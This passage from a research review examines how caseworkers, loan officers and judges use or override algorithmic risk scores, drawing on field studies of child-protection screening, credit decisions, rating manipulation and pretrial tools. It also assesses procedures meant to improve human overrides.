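Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran a separate trial of a similar tool at another child-protection agency. By Grimon and Mills' account, team discussions were slightly shorter with the tool and there was some change in investigation rates, but the trial was too small to detect effects on what happened to children later. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and the researchers assigned the tool to teams by day instead of to households, so a family reported twice could be in the control group the first time and have a score the second. That makes the two groups more alike and any lasting effect harder to see.

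The same three researchers and Martin Eiermann later studied what caseworkers say to one another about a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of these discussions, which are better evidence than workers' memories of how they used a tool. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool gave too much weight to the past and to particular risk factors, or lacked context. They were unlikely to change a decision to match the score.

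Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool. The workers' objections were reasonable, since such tools do rely on old records and miss current events. But workers could raise the same objections to almost any score, right or wrong, so the objections don't help to spot a miscalculation like Allegheny's.

In interviews, Allegheny's screeners similarly described looking at the whole case and adjusting for the tool's limitations. They had little opportunity to learn whether their adjustments were any good, because they normally didn't hear what happened to a family after they made a recommendation.

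### Racial gaps in investigations

When teams in the Colorado trial could not see the risk scores, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with below-median scores. When teams could see the scores, the rates were about the same. These results are uncertain because the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Across all scores, showing teams the score reduced investigations of Black children by an estimated 13 percentage points, with wide uncertainty.

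Grimon and Mills had also reported strong statistical evidence that the tool narrowed gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others. They later traced the apparent strength of that evidence to an error in how their software ran the test. The estimated gaps still shrank by half or more, but the changes could be due to chance.

Allegheny County is a better place to study race, because more than half of its referrals involve a Black child. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses reports from 2010 to 2020 to compare racial gaps before and after the county adopted its tool in August 2016. Before then, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to send a report for investigation if it was about a Black child than if it was about a white child. That gap shrank by 3.3 points after the tool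 was adopted. The gap in removals from home within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or about half.

Rittenhouse and colleagues disclosed in their 2023 draft that two of the three researchers built the tool under contract to the county. The study also lacks random assignment, so it assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. The gap had been steady before 2016, which supports the assumption, but a separate change in county practice after 2016 could still have affected the gap. For removals, the researchers also compared these reports with others that state law required the county to investigate regardless of score, and got a similar result.

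The gap narrowed mainly among high-risk reports, for which the software defaulted to investigation. A default can narrow a gap by increasing investigations of white families. If screeners were investigating 75% of high-risk Black families and 60% of high-risk white families, a default that raised both rates to 80% would eliminate the gap while increasing investigations of both groups. In Colorado, the gap seems to have narrowed because teams investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, which affects families very differently.

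The default probably can't explain the whole change in Allegheny, because the software failed to show most of the high-risk flags for at least the tool's first year. Rittenhouse and colleagues grouped families by recalculated scores, which often differed from the scores screeners saw. They also found that racial gaps varied less from one screener to another after the tool arrived, so a more consistent approach to family histories may have contributed to the change.

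### The tool before and after, or the tool alone

Other researchers have compared the screeners' decisions with what the score alone would have produced. A 2022 analysis of four years of Allegheny decisions, which Rittenhouse and colleagues discuss, estimated that relying on the tool alone would have led to a 20-point gap between Black and white children. The gap was 9 points when screeners made the decisions. Fogliato and colleagues made both comparisons in their study of the miscalculated scores.

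| Study | Gap before the tool | Gap with screeners using the tool | Gap if the tool decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 11 points | about 8 points | not estimated |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| Analysis of four years of decisions | not estimated | 9 points | 20 points |

It can be true both that the tool reduced the gap and that the screeners reduced the tool's gap. A county deciding whether to adopt a tool needs to know how the gap would change from its present level, while one deciding whether to let staff override a tool needs to know what the tool would do without them. The 9 and 20 points in the last row are relevant only to the second decision. If the gap had been 5 points before 2016, the screeners would still have narrowed the tool's gap, but introducing the tool would have widened the gap from its earlier level.

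Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap narrowed when the tool was introduced, while Fogliato and colleagues found no change. The studies used different sets of reports, and a change of 3 points is small enough that this could explain their different results.

The size of the gap also depends on which children the researchers compare. Before the tool, the gap between Black and white children was 11 points overall and 6 points among children with the same risk score. It was 8.8 to 10.5 points among children with the same potential for future maltreatment, which the researchers had to estimate.

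The last two figures can differ even if the score is equally accurate for both races. Suppose children with high scores have a 30% chance of future maltreatment and children with low scores have a 10% chance, regardless of race. Half of Black children and a quarter of white children have high scores, and screeners investigate only the children with high scores. At any given score, there is no racial gap in investigations. But among children who would not suffer maltreatment, screeners investigate about 44% of those who are Black and 21% of those who are white, because a larger share of these Black children have high scores. Whether the system seems fair therefore depends on whether one compares children with the same score or children with the same outcome.

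### When the score influences its own test

These studies mostly measure success by events that a child-protection agency helps to cause, such as investigations, services and removals. If workers act on a score, those events will tend to make it look accurate.

As an extreme example, suppose a tool scores families at random. Of 1,000 equally dangerous families, it labels 500 high-risk and 500 low-risk. Workers investigate 80% of the high-risk families and 20% of the low-risk ones. One investigation in ten ends in a removal, and no child is removed without an investigation.

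| | Families | Investigated | Children removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 500 | 400 | 40 |
| Labelled low-risk | 500 | 100 | 10 |

The "high-risk" families are four times as likely to lose a child, even though the labels contain no information. Measured against removals, the tool would have an AUC of about 0.66, within the range of the pretrial tools that researchers have judged good. If the agency then trained a new version on these records, that version would repeat whatever pattern the first labels happened to have.

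Real scores contain real information, so they have this problem only to a degree. Allegheny and Colorado both kept the score from investigators, which helps because the score then can't affect how they judge the home. It can still affect which families are investigated, though. In the example, the whole illusion comes from that choice, so hiding the score from investigators would not remove it.

In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, an official evaluation of the Allegheny tool, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency took further action, and a decision to close a report as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. These outcomes don't reliably show whether the decision was right. Further action partly reflects the agency's habits, and a family that nobody reports again may be safe or may have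 withdrawn from the people who would notice a problem.

Allegheny County stopped using the tool to predict repeat reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, according to a 2024 research summary from its Department of Human Services. Later versions predict removal from the home, which is more serious than a repeat report but depends even more on official decisions.

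Rittenhouse and colleagues also used removals to count errors. By that measure, screeners made fewer needless investigations and missed fewer children in both racial groups after the county introduced the tool. The result is encouraging, but it shows that screeners got better at finding families from which the county would remove a child, and is weaker evidence that they got better at finding children in danger. Similarly, a rise in placements among high-scoring children in the Northampton trial could mean that workers protected children better or that they followed the score more closely.

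Colorado's hospital records are valuable because doctors treating an injury have no reason to know the child's score. The Colorado trial would have looked like a failure if judged by the agency's own records. Removals did not detectably change, and repeat reports fell by only 5%, which could be due to chance. Reports from the police, which investigations tend to confirm, fell by 12.5%, while reports from schools and other educators rose by 7.6%, but neither change was statistically significant.

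Hospital records are also incomplete, since a neglected child may never see a doctor. An investigation can itself lead to a medical visit, so Grimon and Mills left out the first 30 days after each report. They found no significant change in how often children went to hospital overall. Confirmed maltreatment was too rare to study alone, at about 12 hospital visits per 1,000 children in the control group, so they had to rely on injuries and emergencies, many of which have nothing to do with abuse.

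## What loan officers add to a credit score, and what they take away

Lenders can check their decisions more easily than child-protection agencies can, because they can see whether a borrower pays on time. Many loan officers also speak to the applicant, so they can learn things that no score includes. But some earn more when they lend more, which gives them a reason to override a low score even when the score is accurate.

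### What an officer may know

Lending researchers use the term "soft information" for private information that is hard to put in a database. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) quotes examples from officers' notes at a Chinese small-business lender. One borrower's debts had grown because of a house renovation, which was now finished. Another expected to settle a lawsuit within two months, after which the business would have cash again. A credit score can reflect the debt or the lawsuit, but usually not the explanation in the officer's notes.

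Companies that sell to other businesses on credit also hear things about their customers. Records in *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) include a rumour that a customer had lost its biggest client. In another case, a customer desperately short of cash promised to pay one supplier eventually because that supplier had offered generous terms from the start.

This kind of information can predict repayment. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied more than 30,000 loans that a different Chinese lender made without a scoring algorithm between 2011 and 2015. Officers read each file and could then phone the borrower. Liu trained a model to imitate each officer's decisions from the recorded facts, and treated the part of those decisions the model could not explain as the effect of soft information. That part strongly predicted how the loans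 turned out.

The officers used the recorded facts much less well. They relied on 25 to 56 variables, while 147 were useful in a model trained to predict repayment. Giving the larger loans to the borrowers that model ranked higher would have raised profit by at least 38%. An officer who sees a good score is therefore likely to add more by finding out things that are not in the file than by rereading it.

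Soft information is hard for anyone but the loan officer to verify, so the officer can also use it to justify a bad loan. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a corporate experiment that switched loan officers from fixed salaries to volume-based pay. Officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%. Officers' recommendations had more influence on approvals but conveyed no more information.

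Career worries can also distort what officers report. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) found that officers at a commercial bank left out bad news about borrowers when it reflected poorly on themselves. Their reports became more accurate when they expected a colleague to take over the borrower, because officers look worse when a successor uncovers a problem than when they admit it themselves.

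### A slider for 428 lenders

The lenders in the experiment by Costello and colleagues were companies that let business customers pay for goods later. They subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time. (Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.) The service gives each customer a score from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit line, the most the lender should let that customer owe. These loans carry no interest, so the lender mainly decides how much credit to give.

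On November 30, 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider set to the recommended credit line. The company told them to move the slider up or down if they had private information about the customer. The other half still saw a fixed number.

Lenders without the slider could still depart from the recommendation, but some needed a manager's approval, and most used the Credit2B report to document the loan. Lenders with the slider could change the figure in the report itself, so they had no mismatch to explain when they overrode the recommendation. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine.

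Credit2B did not save the slider settings, so nobody knows how often lenders moved it. The researchers instead measured the gap between what each lender lent and the recommended line. Before the experiment, the average gap was about 51% of the recommended line in both groups. It then grew by 18 percentage points more among lenders with the slider, or by 13 points in a stricter comparison of loans to the same customer in the same month. In the first month, 99% of the lenders with the slider widened their average gap by more than 20%.

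The large changes were mostly upward. The slider widened the gap between the recommended credit and what lenders gave by about 49 points when they gave more than recommended and about 8 points when they gave less, though cuts can't exceed 100%. Total lending did not detectably change, so lenders seem to have balanced a few large increases with many small cuts. They also shifted credit toward customers with lower scores.

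Lenders with the slider had better results over the next two months. The share of their credit that slipped from current to late fell by about 13 percentage points relative to the other lenders. (The figure in the paper is 13%, but the outcome appears to be a share of the loan.) Their customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit bureau, improved by 2.8 points out of 100. The chance of a debt going to a collection agency fell by 0.6 percentage points, which is hard to take literally because only about 0.5% of customers were in collection when the experiment began.

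The benefit was concentrated among private companies with no Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter account, where late payment fell by 18 points. It fell by 4.5 points for private companies with an account and by 1 point for publicly traded ones, but these two changes could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model already captures much of what companies publish about themselves, leaving a person less to add. In one of their samples, companies without an account received only about 11% of the loans to private companies, so discretion may have helped with a small part of the lending.

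The slider seems to have increased late payment by 25 points among customers that many suppliers were competing for, although the evidence for an increase is weak. The lenders may have accepted the risk to win business, since their sales orders also grew. If so, they were pursuing a different aim from the one the model was built for, as Virginia's judges may have done when they spared young defendants.

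But the data on orders don't show which customers placed them. The estimated increase is also suspiciously large. The paper puts it at 68%, but the underlying coefficient implies that orders nearly doubled in two months, with no detectable change in total lending. The margin of error runs from an increase of about 4% to one of more than 270%.

The results for different groups of customers don't fit together well either. Late payment fell by 13 points overall, but when customers are split by competition, it fell by 5 points in one group and rose by 25 in the other. Chance could explain the mismatch, because those two figures are noisy. The researchers did not register the groups in advance, though an automated search for the customers whose credit the slider changed most found similar customers. The experiment is good evidence that some lenders had useful information that the model lacked,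 but much weaker evidence of how much that information was worth.

### Officers who see an AI's recommendation

The lender that Chen and colleagues studied relied on loan officers until 2020 and on an AI model alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It then brought officers back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rate at 24%, which limited how much it could charge risky borrowers. The machine-learning model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. The lender assigns each application at random to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour before deciding.

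Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. For each loan, they calculated

value added = (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) ÷ amount lent

The average was 0.209%, or about 340 yuan on a loan of 162,000 yuan. The officer's changes reduced the profit on about 43% of loans.

Nobody borrowed on the AI's terms, so the researchers had to estimate what those terms would have earned. They assumed a borrower offered a smaller credit line would have drawn proportionally less and been just as likely to repay. On average, officers approved larger loans than the AI recommended (162,000 yuan instead of 127,000), with longer repayment periods and lower interest rates. The difference in loan size explains most of the variation in value added.

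This method can make officers look better just for lending more. Suppose the AI recommends lending 100,000 yuan at 16% and the officer lends 150,000 at 14%. Ignoring the lender's costs, a year's interest is 16,000 yuan on the AI's terms and 21,000 on the officer's, so the officer seems to have added 5,000. But if the lender could have lent the other 50,000 to someone else at 16%, it would have earned 24,000 in total, which is 3,000 more than it earned from the officer's loan. The small positive average is therefore weak evidence that officers improved on the AI.

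The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans in the study. This doesn't show that officers overrode most of the AI's rejections, because privacy law prevents the lender from keeping records of applicants it turned down. Hardly any borrowers failed to repay, so Chen and colleagues could not use defaults to test whether the overrides were right. Instead, they assumed that if the lender had followed the AI's recommendation to reject these loans, it would have lent the money to other borrowers at the previous month's average rate.

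Comparisons between loans are more informative, because a flaw in the method that affects all loans alike will not distort them. They suggest that officers added the most when they had learned something specific about the borrower:

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Value added, compared with other loans | Approximate average for these loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes mention support from the borrower's family | 13% | +0.46 points | +0.6% |
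| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 points | +0.6% |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 points | 0.0% |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | 41% | −0.70 points | −0.2% |
| Sales employee was in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 points | −0.3% |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | 5% | −1.00 points | −0.7% |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 points | −0.7% |

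The last column combines the study's differences with its overall average and leaves out its statistical controls, so it is only a rough guide. It suggests that officers' changes lost money on average in several common situations. Officers did badly when they were behind on approvals, and the lender added to the pressure by displaying everyone's progress on a large screen.

Officers did worse with borrowers from their own home towns, which suggests favouritism, even though the shared background could have given them better information. In remote areas, the problem may be that officers rarely visit the local sales employees, who help applicants apply and may present them too favourably.

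Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results with borrowers who had several loans to algorithm aversion. They argue that the AI is better at complicated cases, so officers should have left its recommendations alone. One officer did tell them that "we have better judgement than the model". But officers may simply find these cases hard, even if they trust the AI. The researchers also treat asking for documents that the AI has already processed as algorithm aversion. Officers who did so added less value, but checking the documents might also reveal that the AI had the wrong facts.

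In July 2024, the lender began to base half of each officer's evaluation on the default rate of recent loans and half on how many loans the officer approved. Soft information then added more value, and home-town ties and remote locations no longer did significant harm. But falling behind colleagues and signs of algorithm aversion and fatigue did more harm than before. The lender also separated its loan-approval and sales departments around the same time, so the new evaluation may not have caused all these changes.

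### Replacing the officer

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies a car-loan company that randomly assigned 140,000 applications either to human underwriters, who assessed them and set loan terms, or to an algorithm that did both. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. These differences are relative, so if 10% of the underwriters' loans had defaulted, about 9.3% of the algorithm's would have.

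People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the human underwriters' results got much worse, while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady. The algorithm's advantage was also larger near thresholds where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the company's. According to Chen and colleagues, underwriters had an incentive to set prices too low to win customers from competing lenders. Some of the algorithm's advantage may therefore come from removing this incentive rather than from better prediction. Jansen and colleagues also had to estimate defaults on loans that were still running, using a model with an AUC of 0.71.

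The experiment does not show how people respond to a score, because it compares human underwriting with full automation, and no group made decisions both before and after seeing the algorithm's recommendation. An underwriter who does worse than the algorithm alone could still improve the algorithm's decisions by correcting a few of them, as the lenders with sliders seem to have done. But an underwriter might also override the algorithm in the complex cases where it performs best, as the Chinese officers did with borrowers who had several loans.

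An algorithm's advantage can also shrink when conditions change. In *Models behaving badly* (2025), Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz examined online small-business lending in March 2020, when the pandemic created a risk that lenders' models no longer suited the economy. In *When Models Fail* (2025), Khoei found that, during the pandemic, defaults on automated car loans rose relative to defaults on loans underwritten by people. A person who knows that restaurants have just closed can correct a model trained on data from years when they were open.

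### Changing the score instead of overriding it

Loan officers can still have discretion when a lender forbids overrides, because they may control the facts that go into the score. Berg, Puri and Rocholl found this in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), which studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank from May 2008 to June 2010.

The bank's officers typed in each applicant's details, and its software returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). If the rating was worse than the cutoff, the software rejected the application, and the officer could not override the rejection. But the officer could change the details and ask for a new rating. Officers earned a bonus of up to 25% of their salary. The bonus depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid.

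In one application for a €4,000 loan, the officer first entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one step short of the cutoff of 11. The officer changed the income to €1,950 and the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed. The officer changed them back to €10,000 and issued the loan.

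Officers might have good reasons to change an entry, such as correcting a typing mistake, so Berg and colleagues looked at where the repeated attempts occurred. When the cutoff was 14, officers made an average of 2.1 attempts for applications that first scored 14 and 3.2 for those that first scored 15. After the bank tightened the cutoff to 11 in January 2009, they made an average of 1.9 attempts for applications that first scored 11 and 2.8 for those that first scored 12. The jump in attempts moved with the cutoff, which would not have happened if typing mistakes had caused it.

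Loans also defaulted more often when officers had improved the rating to meet the cutoff. Under the stricter cutoff, among loans that passed with a final rating of exactly 11, 7.8% defaulted within a year if the officer had made one or two attempts and 10.1% if the officer had made more. Only the original rating helped to predict default. If officers had been correcting mistakes, the change in the rating should have helped too. Defaults were also more common when the attempts came in quick succession and when officers had reduced the applicant's debts or expenses, since it is easier to leave those out than to invent income.

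In the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg, Puri and Rocholl report that manipulation was widespread and that low-performing officers did more of it toward the end of the year. They estimate that the manipulation lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

Adherence at this bank was perfect by design, since every loan it issued had a passing rating. The bank's main systems kept only the final attempt, and the researchers could see the earlier ones only because one little-used risk-management system had saved them. A reviewer who compared the final rating with the final entries would have found that they matched. The person who read the documents at the bank was also the one who made the score wrong, whereas screeners in Allegheny County could protect families from a wrong score by reading the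 records.

It is unclear how often this happens outside lending, because none of the court studies described here recorded every attempt at a score the way the European bank's system did. Someone other than the judge usually calculates a bail score, and the mistakes on Maryland's sentencing worksheets appeared to be accidental. Staff have more room to slant an answer when a tool relies on interviews or questionnaires than when it draws on court databases.

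### How lending differs from the courts

When loan officers in these studies overrode the tool, they mostly extended more credit. Judges' overrides were more mixed, with many harsh ones in New York and many lenient ones in the mid-Atlantic city.

Pay is a likely reason for the loan officers' leniency. The evidence is fairly strong, because officers' behaviour changed when an employer altered their pay or moved a cutoff. The closest equivalent for judges is the study in which those facing reelection more often followed recommendations to detain. Bonuses may push loan officers toward approval while fear of blame pushes judges toward detention, but no study in this report compares the two professions directly.

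Lenders also learn about mistakes sooner, since a missed payment can show up within weeks. But they see outcomes only for the borrowers they approve, just as courts see outcomes only for the defendants they release, and the officer who approved a loan may not learn how it turned out. At the European bank, another department took over each loan after the officer issued it. None of these studies tested whether officers get better at overriding a score when they learn how their loans turned out, so the idea that feedback makes them better reviewers than judges is still a guess.

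The consequences of a mistake are easier to calculate in lending than in bail decisions. A lender can compare the loss on a bad loan with the interest on good ones, whereas researchers in Dane County had to ask how many missed arrests should count as much as one needless bail decision. But profit measures only the effect on the lender, and none of the four main lending studies estimated the harm to applicants who were refused but would have repaid.

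An officer who approved a loan against the AI's advice could have added to the Chinese lender's profit but left the borrower worse off. The lender rarely lost the money it lent, partly because its collectors could pressure borrowers by contacting their relatives and business associates, which Chen and colleagues describe as public shaming.

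## Procedures and rules meant to make people catch a score's errors

Some researchers have tried to improve people's overrides, and much of this work has again involved loans. Ideally, a procedure would lead people to override a score more often when it is wrong and less often when it is right. A procedure that only gets people to follow the score more closely can raise their accuracy while also leading them to copy more of its errors.

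### Showing loan evaluators the algorithm's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes an experiment that varied how much information evaluators had about each loan applicant and whether they could see the main reasons for the algorithm's recommendation. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) described the experiment less specifically, reporting that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations.

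Each evaluator first decided alone, then saw the recommendation and made a final decision. The final decisions were better than both the evaluators' first decisions and the algorithm's. According to Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, showing the reasons for the recommendation helped when evaluators had a lot of information about the applicant but did harm when they had little. Everyone decided alone first, so the experiment can't show whether that step helped.

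Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was usually right and that the gains came from a small number of corrections. Seeing the reasons made evaluators' disagreements with the algorithm more accurate, but not much more frequent. Evaluators wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, though decisions got worse when they disagreed too often.

Evaluators did best when they overrode recommendations whose reasons seemed to contradict each other. In a hypothetical case, the algorithm recommends rejecting an applicant but lists a steady income and a clean payment record among its main reasons. An evaluator can notice this conflict without knowing whether the applicant will repay. Showing the reasons might also expose a miscalculation like Allegheny County's, but it would not help evaluators catch a wrong prediction based on accurate facts and sensible reasons,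 because nothing would look inconsistent.

*1+1>2?* (2025), an earlier experiment by Lu and Zhang at a Chinese microlender, found a similar pattern. Evaluators saw either 12 facts about each applicant or about 70, including shopping habits and phone use. With the longer list, default rates were 10.6% for people alone, 5.2% for the AI alone and 3.1% for people who saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, according to W. P. Carey News' *Better together* (2025), an article from Arizona State's business school. People did not improve on the AI's performance when they had only the longer list or only the explanation.

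The gap between 5.2% and 3.1% is large, but a default rate covers only approved loans, so a group that approved fewer people could have a lower rate without being better at spotting the algorithm's mistakes. The evaluators did seem to correct at least one kind of mistake. The AI relied heavily on applicants' online gaming, which favoured men, and the gender gap shrank when people reconsidered its decisions.

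Two other field experiments in microlending come closer to prompting people to question an AI. In one, Lu and three colleagues told evaluators that they were the main authority and the AI was there to assist. The evaluators processed information more deeply and felt more responsible, but the research page reports only that their decisions did not get worse. In the other, evaluators became more accurate when they had to consider the borrower's perspective and circumstances. This suggests that feeling responsible may not be enough to catch errors, and that people also need something specific to look for.

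### Broad categories instead of exact scores

Many agencies show staff a category, such as "high risk", instead of an exact score. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested whether hiding the exact score can improve decisions. In October and November 2024, 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience judged real past applications from the lender Home Credit. They earned 10 cents each time they approved a loan that the borrower had repaid on time or refused one that the borrower had not.

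Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions. In one they had no AI, and in another they saw the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment. In the other three they saw only whether that estimate was above a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%.

The researchers derived the best cutoff in two steps. They began with a lender who knows nothing except the AI's estimate, p. This lender should approve the loan when

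p × gain from a good loan > (1 − p) × loss from a bad loan

The expected gain and expected loss from approving a loan are equal when p, the probability of repayment, is the loss on a bad loan divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on a good one. In the experiment, a correct approval and a correct refusal earned the same bonus, so the cutoff was 50%. If a bad loan cost four times what a good loan earned, the cutoff would be 80%.

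The second step accounts for the person reading the label. Moving the cutoff changes which applicants get a "yes" and how many specialists follow the label, since a "yes" at a 70% cutoff is a stronger endorsement than a "yes" at 30%. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the 50% cutoff is still close to the best one if small changes to it barely affect who follows the label and the people who follow it have fairly typical impressions of their applicants.

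The specialists were right 74% of the time with the 50% cutoff, 70% with the exact estimate and 68% with no AI. With the other two cutoffs, they were right about as often as with no AI: 69% of the time with the 30% cutoff and 67% with the 70% cutoff. Approving every loan would have been right 66% of the time. The 50% cutoff's 4-point advantage over the exact estimate shrank to about 3 points when the researchers compared decisions on the same applications, but remained statistically significant.

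Showing a label such as "above 50%" instead of the exact score can help because people give their own impressions too much weight. Suppose the AI puts an applicant's chance of repayment at 60%, but a specialist has a bad feeling about the application. The specialist may refuse the loan after seeing "60%" but approve it after seeing "above 50%", which sounds more encouraging because it covers everyone from 51% to 99%.

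The specialists in this experiment had no information that the AI lacked, so they did better to follow it. Following it every time would have been right in 82% of cases. The experiment therefore tested whether a label makes people follow a better predictor more closely, not whether a label helps them catch the predictor's errors.

Showing a label instead of a number could easily make errors harder to catch. A loan officer who has learned something worrying about an applicant should be readier to override a 51% estimated chance of repayment than a 95% one, but both appear as "above 50%". A label can also hide a miscalculation. Allegheny quickly fixed the fault that gave newborns a score of 0, because 0 wasn't on the scale. If screeners had seen only "low risk", they would have had less reason to suspect an error.

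Labels may not work everywhere, or for everyone. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite a 2025 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which online volunteers checking facts did no better with labels than with exact scores. When the loan specialists could choose, 69 wanted the exact estimate, 45 wanted a label and 35 wanted no AI.

### Advice designed for the cases people find hard

An agency could also change which cases come with a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this with 1,083 online participants, who each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants could see the job an applicant wanted, and the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Each had a fact that the other lacked, and perfect use of either fact alone would have given the right decision 76% of the time.

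All the engineering applicants were good, so people needed no help with them. Sales and communications were harder, with 60% and 40% good applicants. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of advice:

| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best guess for all applicants of each type | 76.2% |
| As above, but withheld for two types where people might know better | 78.8% |
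| The best guess for sales and communications applicants only, shown for everyone | 81.6% |
| As above, but withheld for the same two types | 80.1% |

Withholding advice helped when the algorithm was making its ordinary best guess, but the most successful version gave advice on every applicant. It differed from the ordinary version only for type E. At least half of all type E applicants were good, so the ordinary version recommended hiring them. Most type E applicants who wanted sales or communications jobs were bad, so the most successful version recommended against hiring anyone of type E.

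That advice was wrong for every type E engineer. The method worked because participants could see that these applicants were engineers and often ignored the advice. A designer who uses this method deliberately accepts errors and expects staff to catch them, which would be dangerous in an office where people had stopped checking.

The method also requires knowing what staff know. McLaughlin and Spiess controlled every fact in their game, and participants could look up how job and personality determined whether an applicant was good, but courts have no such guide to defendants. The researchers suggest training algorithms on the mistakes people make without advice, but for bail that would require knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved had they been released.

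Participants also found complicated advice hard to use. With the last version in the table, a perfectly rational person would have made one mistake in 25 decisions, while participants made about five.

Some lenders send the cases that are hard for the computer to a person. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 19 people who worked in or around consumer lending in Germany, describes a system that shows a green light for approval, red for rejection and yellow when it can't decide. A yellow light sends the application to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the system.

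This division of labour misses cases where the system is confident but wrong. One bank adviser described a couple who planned to live on a severance payment for the ten months before a pension began. The system would have rejected them because they had no income, but a person could see that they had enough money. Staff could override a red light, so they could correct the mistake. The same freedom let them refuse sound customers because another business in the same industry had once defaulted.

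### Pressing judges to follow recommendations

Evidence from bail courts has led some researchers to favour following risk tools more often. RAND found that judges who often followed a pretrial tool's recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did, yet the two groups' defendants had the same recidivism rate. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more. RAND concluded that if judges who rarely followed the tool did so more often, more people could be released with no effect on public safety.

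The stricter judges jailed many more people without visibly reducing crime, which is a reason to doubt their harsh overrides. But RAND compared judges who chose to behave differently and did not test a rule that made judges change. Some of the judges who often followed recommendations may have been lenient already, as Bronx judges seem to be, and might have released the same people without a tool. Judges who follow recommendations under pressure may also respond differently, for example by setting conditions that are hard to meet.

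Virginia has tried such a rule with pretrial officers, who calculate the risk score and pass a recommendation to the judge. Under state guidelines, officers should override no more than 15% of the tool's recommendations and justify each override in writing. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work around the country, 48 of them in Virginia, and found that officers had ways to get around the limit.

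Some officers left the recommendation unchanged but wrote the court a note about aggravating or mitigating circumstances, which didn't count as an override. When a defendant's score was close to a cutoff, one officer went back and changed the answers on employment and drug history to see whether the recommendation changed. These questions leave a lot of room for judgment, and two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether a defendant had to work 20 or 30 hours a week to count as employed.

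The European bank that forbade overrides had the same problem when its loan officers changed applicants' details. In both places, limiting open overrides encouraged hidden ones. These are harder to learn from, because a changed answer conceals the disagreement between person and tool that an open override would have recorded, and it leaves false information in the data.

Some of the overrides that Riley describes had little to do with accuracy. Officers advised against releasing people charged with rape or child abuse because they feared blame if something went wrong, and judges may fear this too. One officer preferred to override the computer and let the judge overrule that advice, so that the judge would be responsible for a release. Requiring a written justification won't stop an officer like that, because a serious charge is easy to cite.

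### What happens when overrides become costly

A rule can make it harder to override a score by requiring a written reason, a supervisor's approval or an awkward conversation. This burdens good and bad overrides equally, unless the bad ones are harder to justify.

Suppose an agency has 100 staff who each override the score ten times a year. Ninety of them are right in 40% of their overrides, and the other ten are right in 80%. Together they correct 440 of the score's errors and make 560 new ones, so the agency makes 120 more errors than if everyone had followed the score. The 90% share of weaker staff matches the estimated share of judges in the mid-Atlantic city who did worse than their tool, but the other figures are invented.

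| Rule | Score's errors corrected | New errors made | Total errors, compared with always following the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 440 | 560 | 120 more |
| Everyone overrides half as often | 220 | 280 | 60 more |
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | the same |
| Only the ten skilled staff may override | 80 | 20 | 60 fewer |
| The skilled staff give up 80% of their overrides and the others 20% | 304 | 436 | 132 more |
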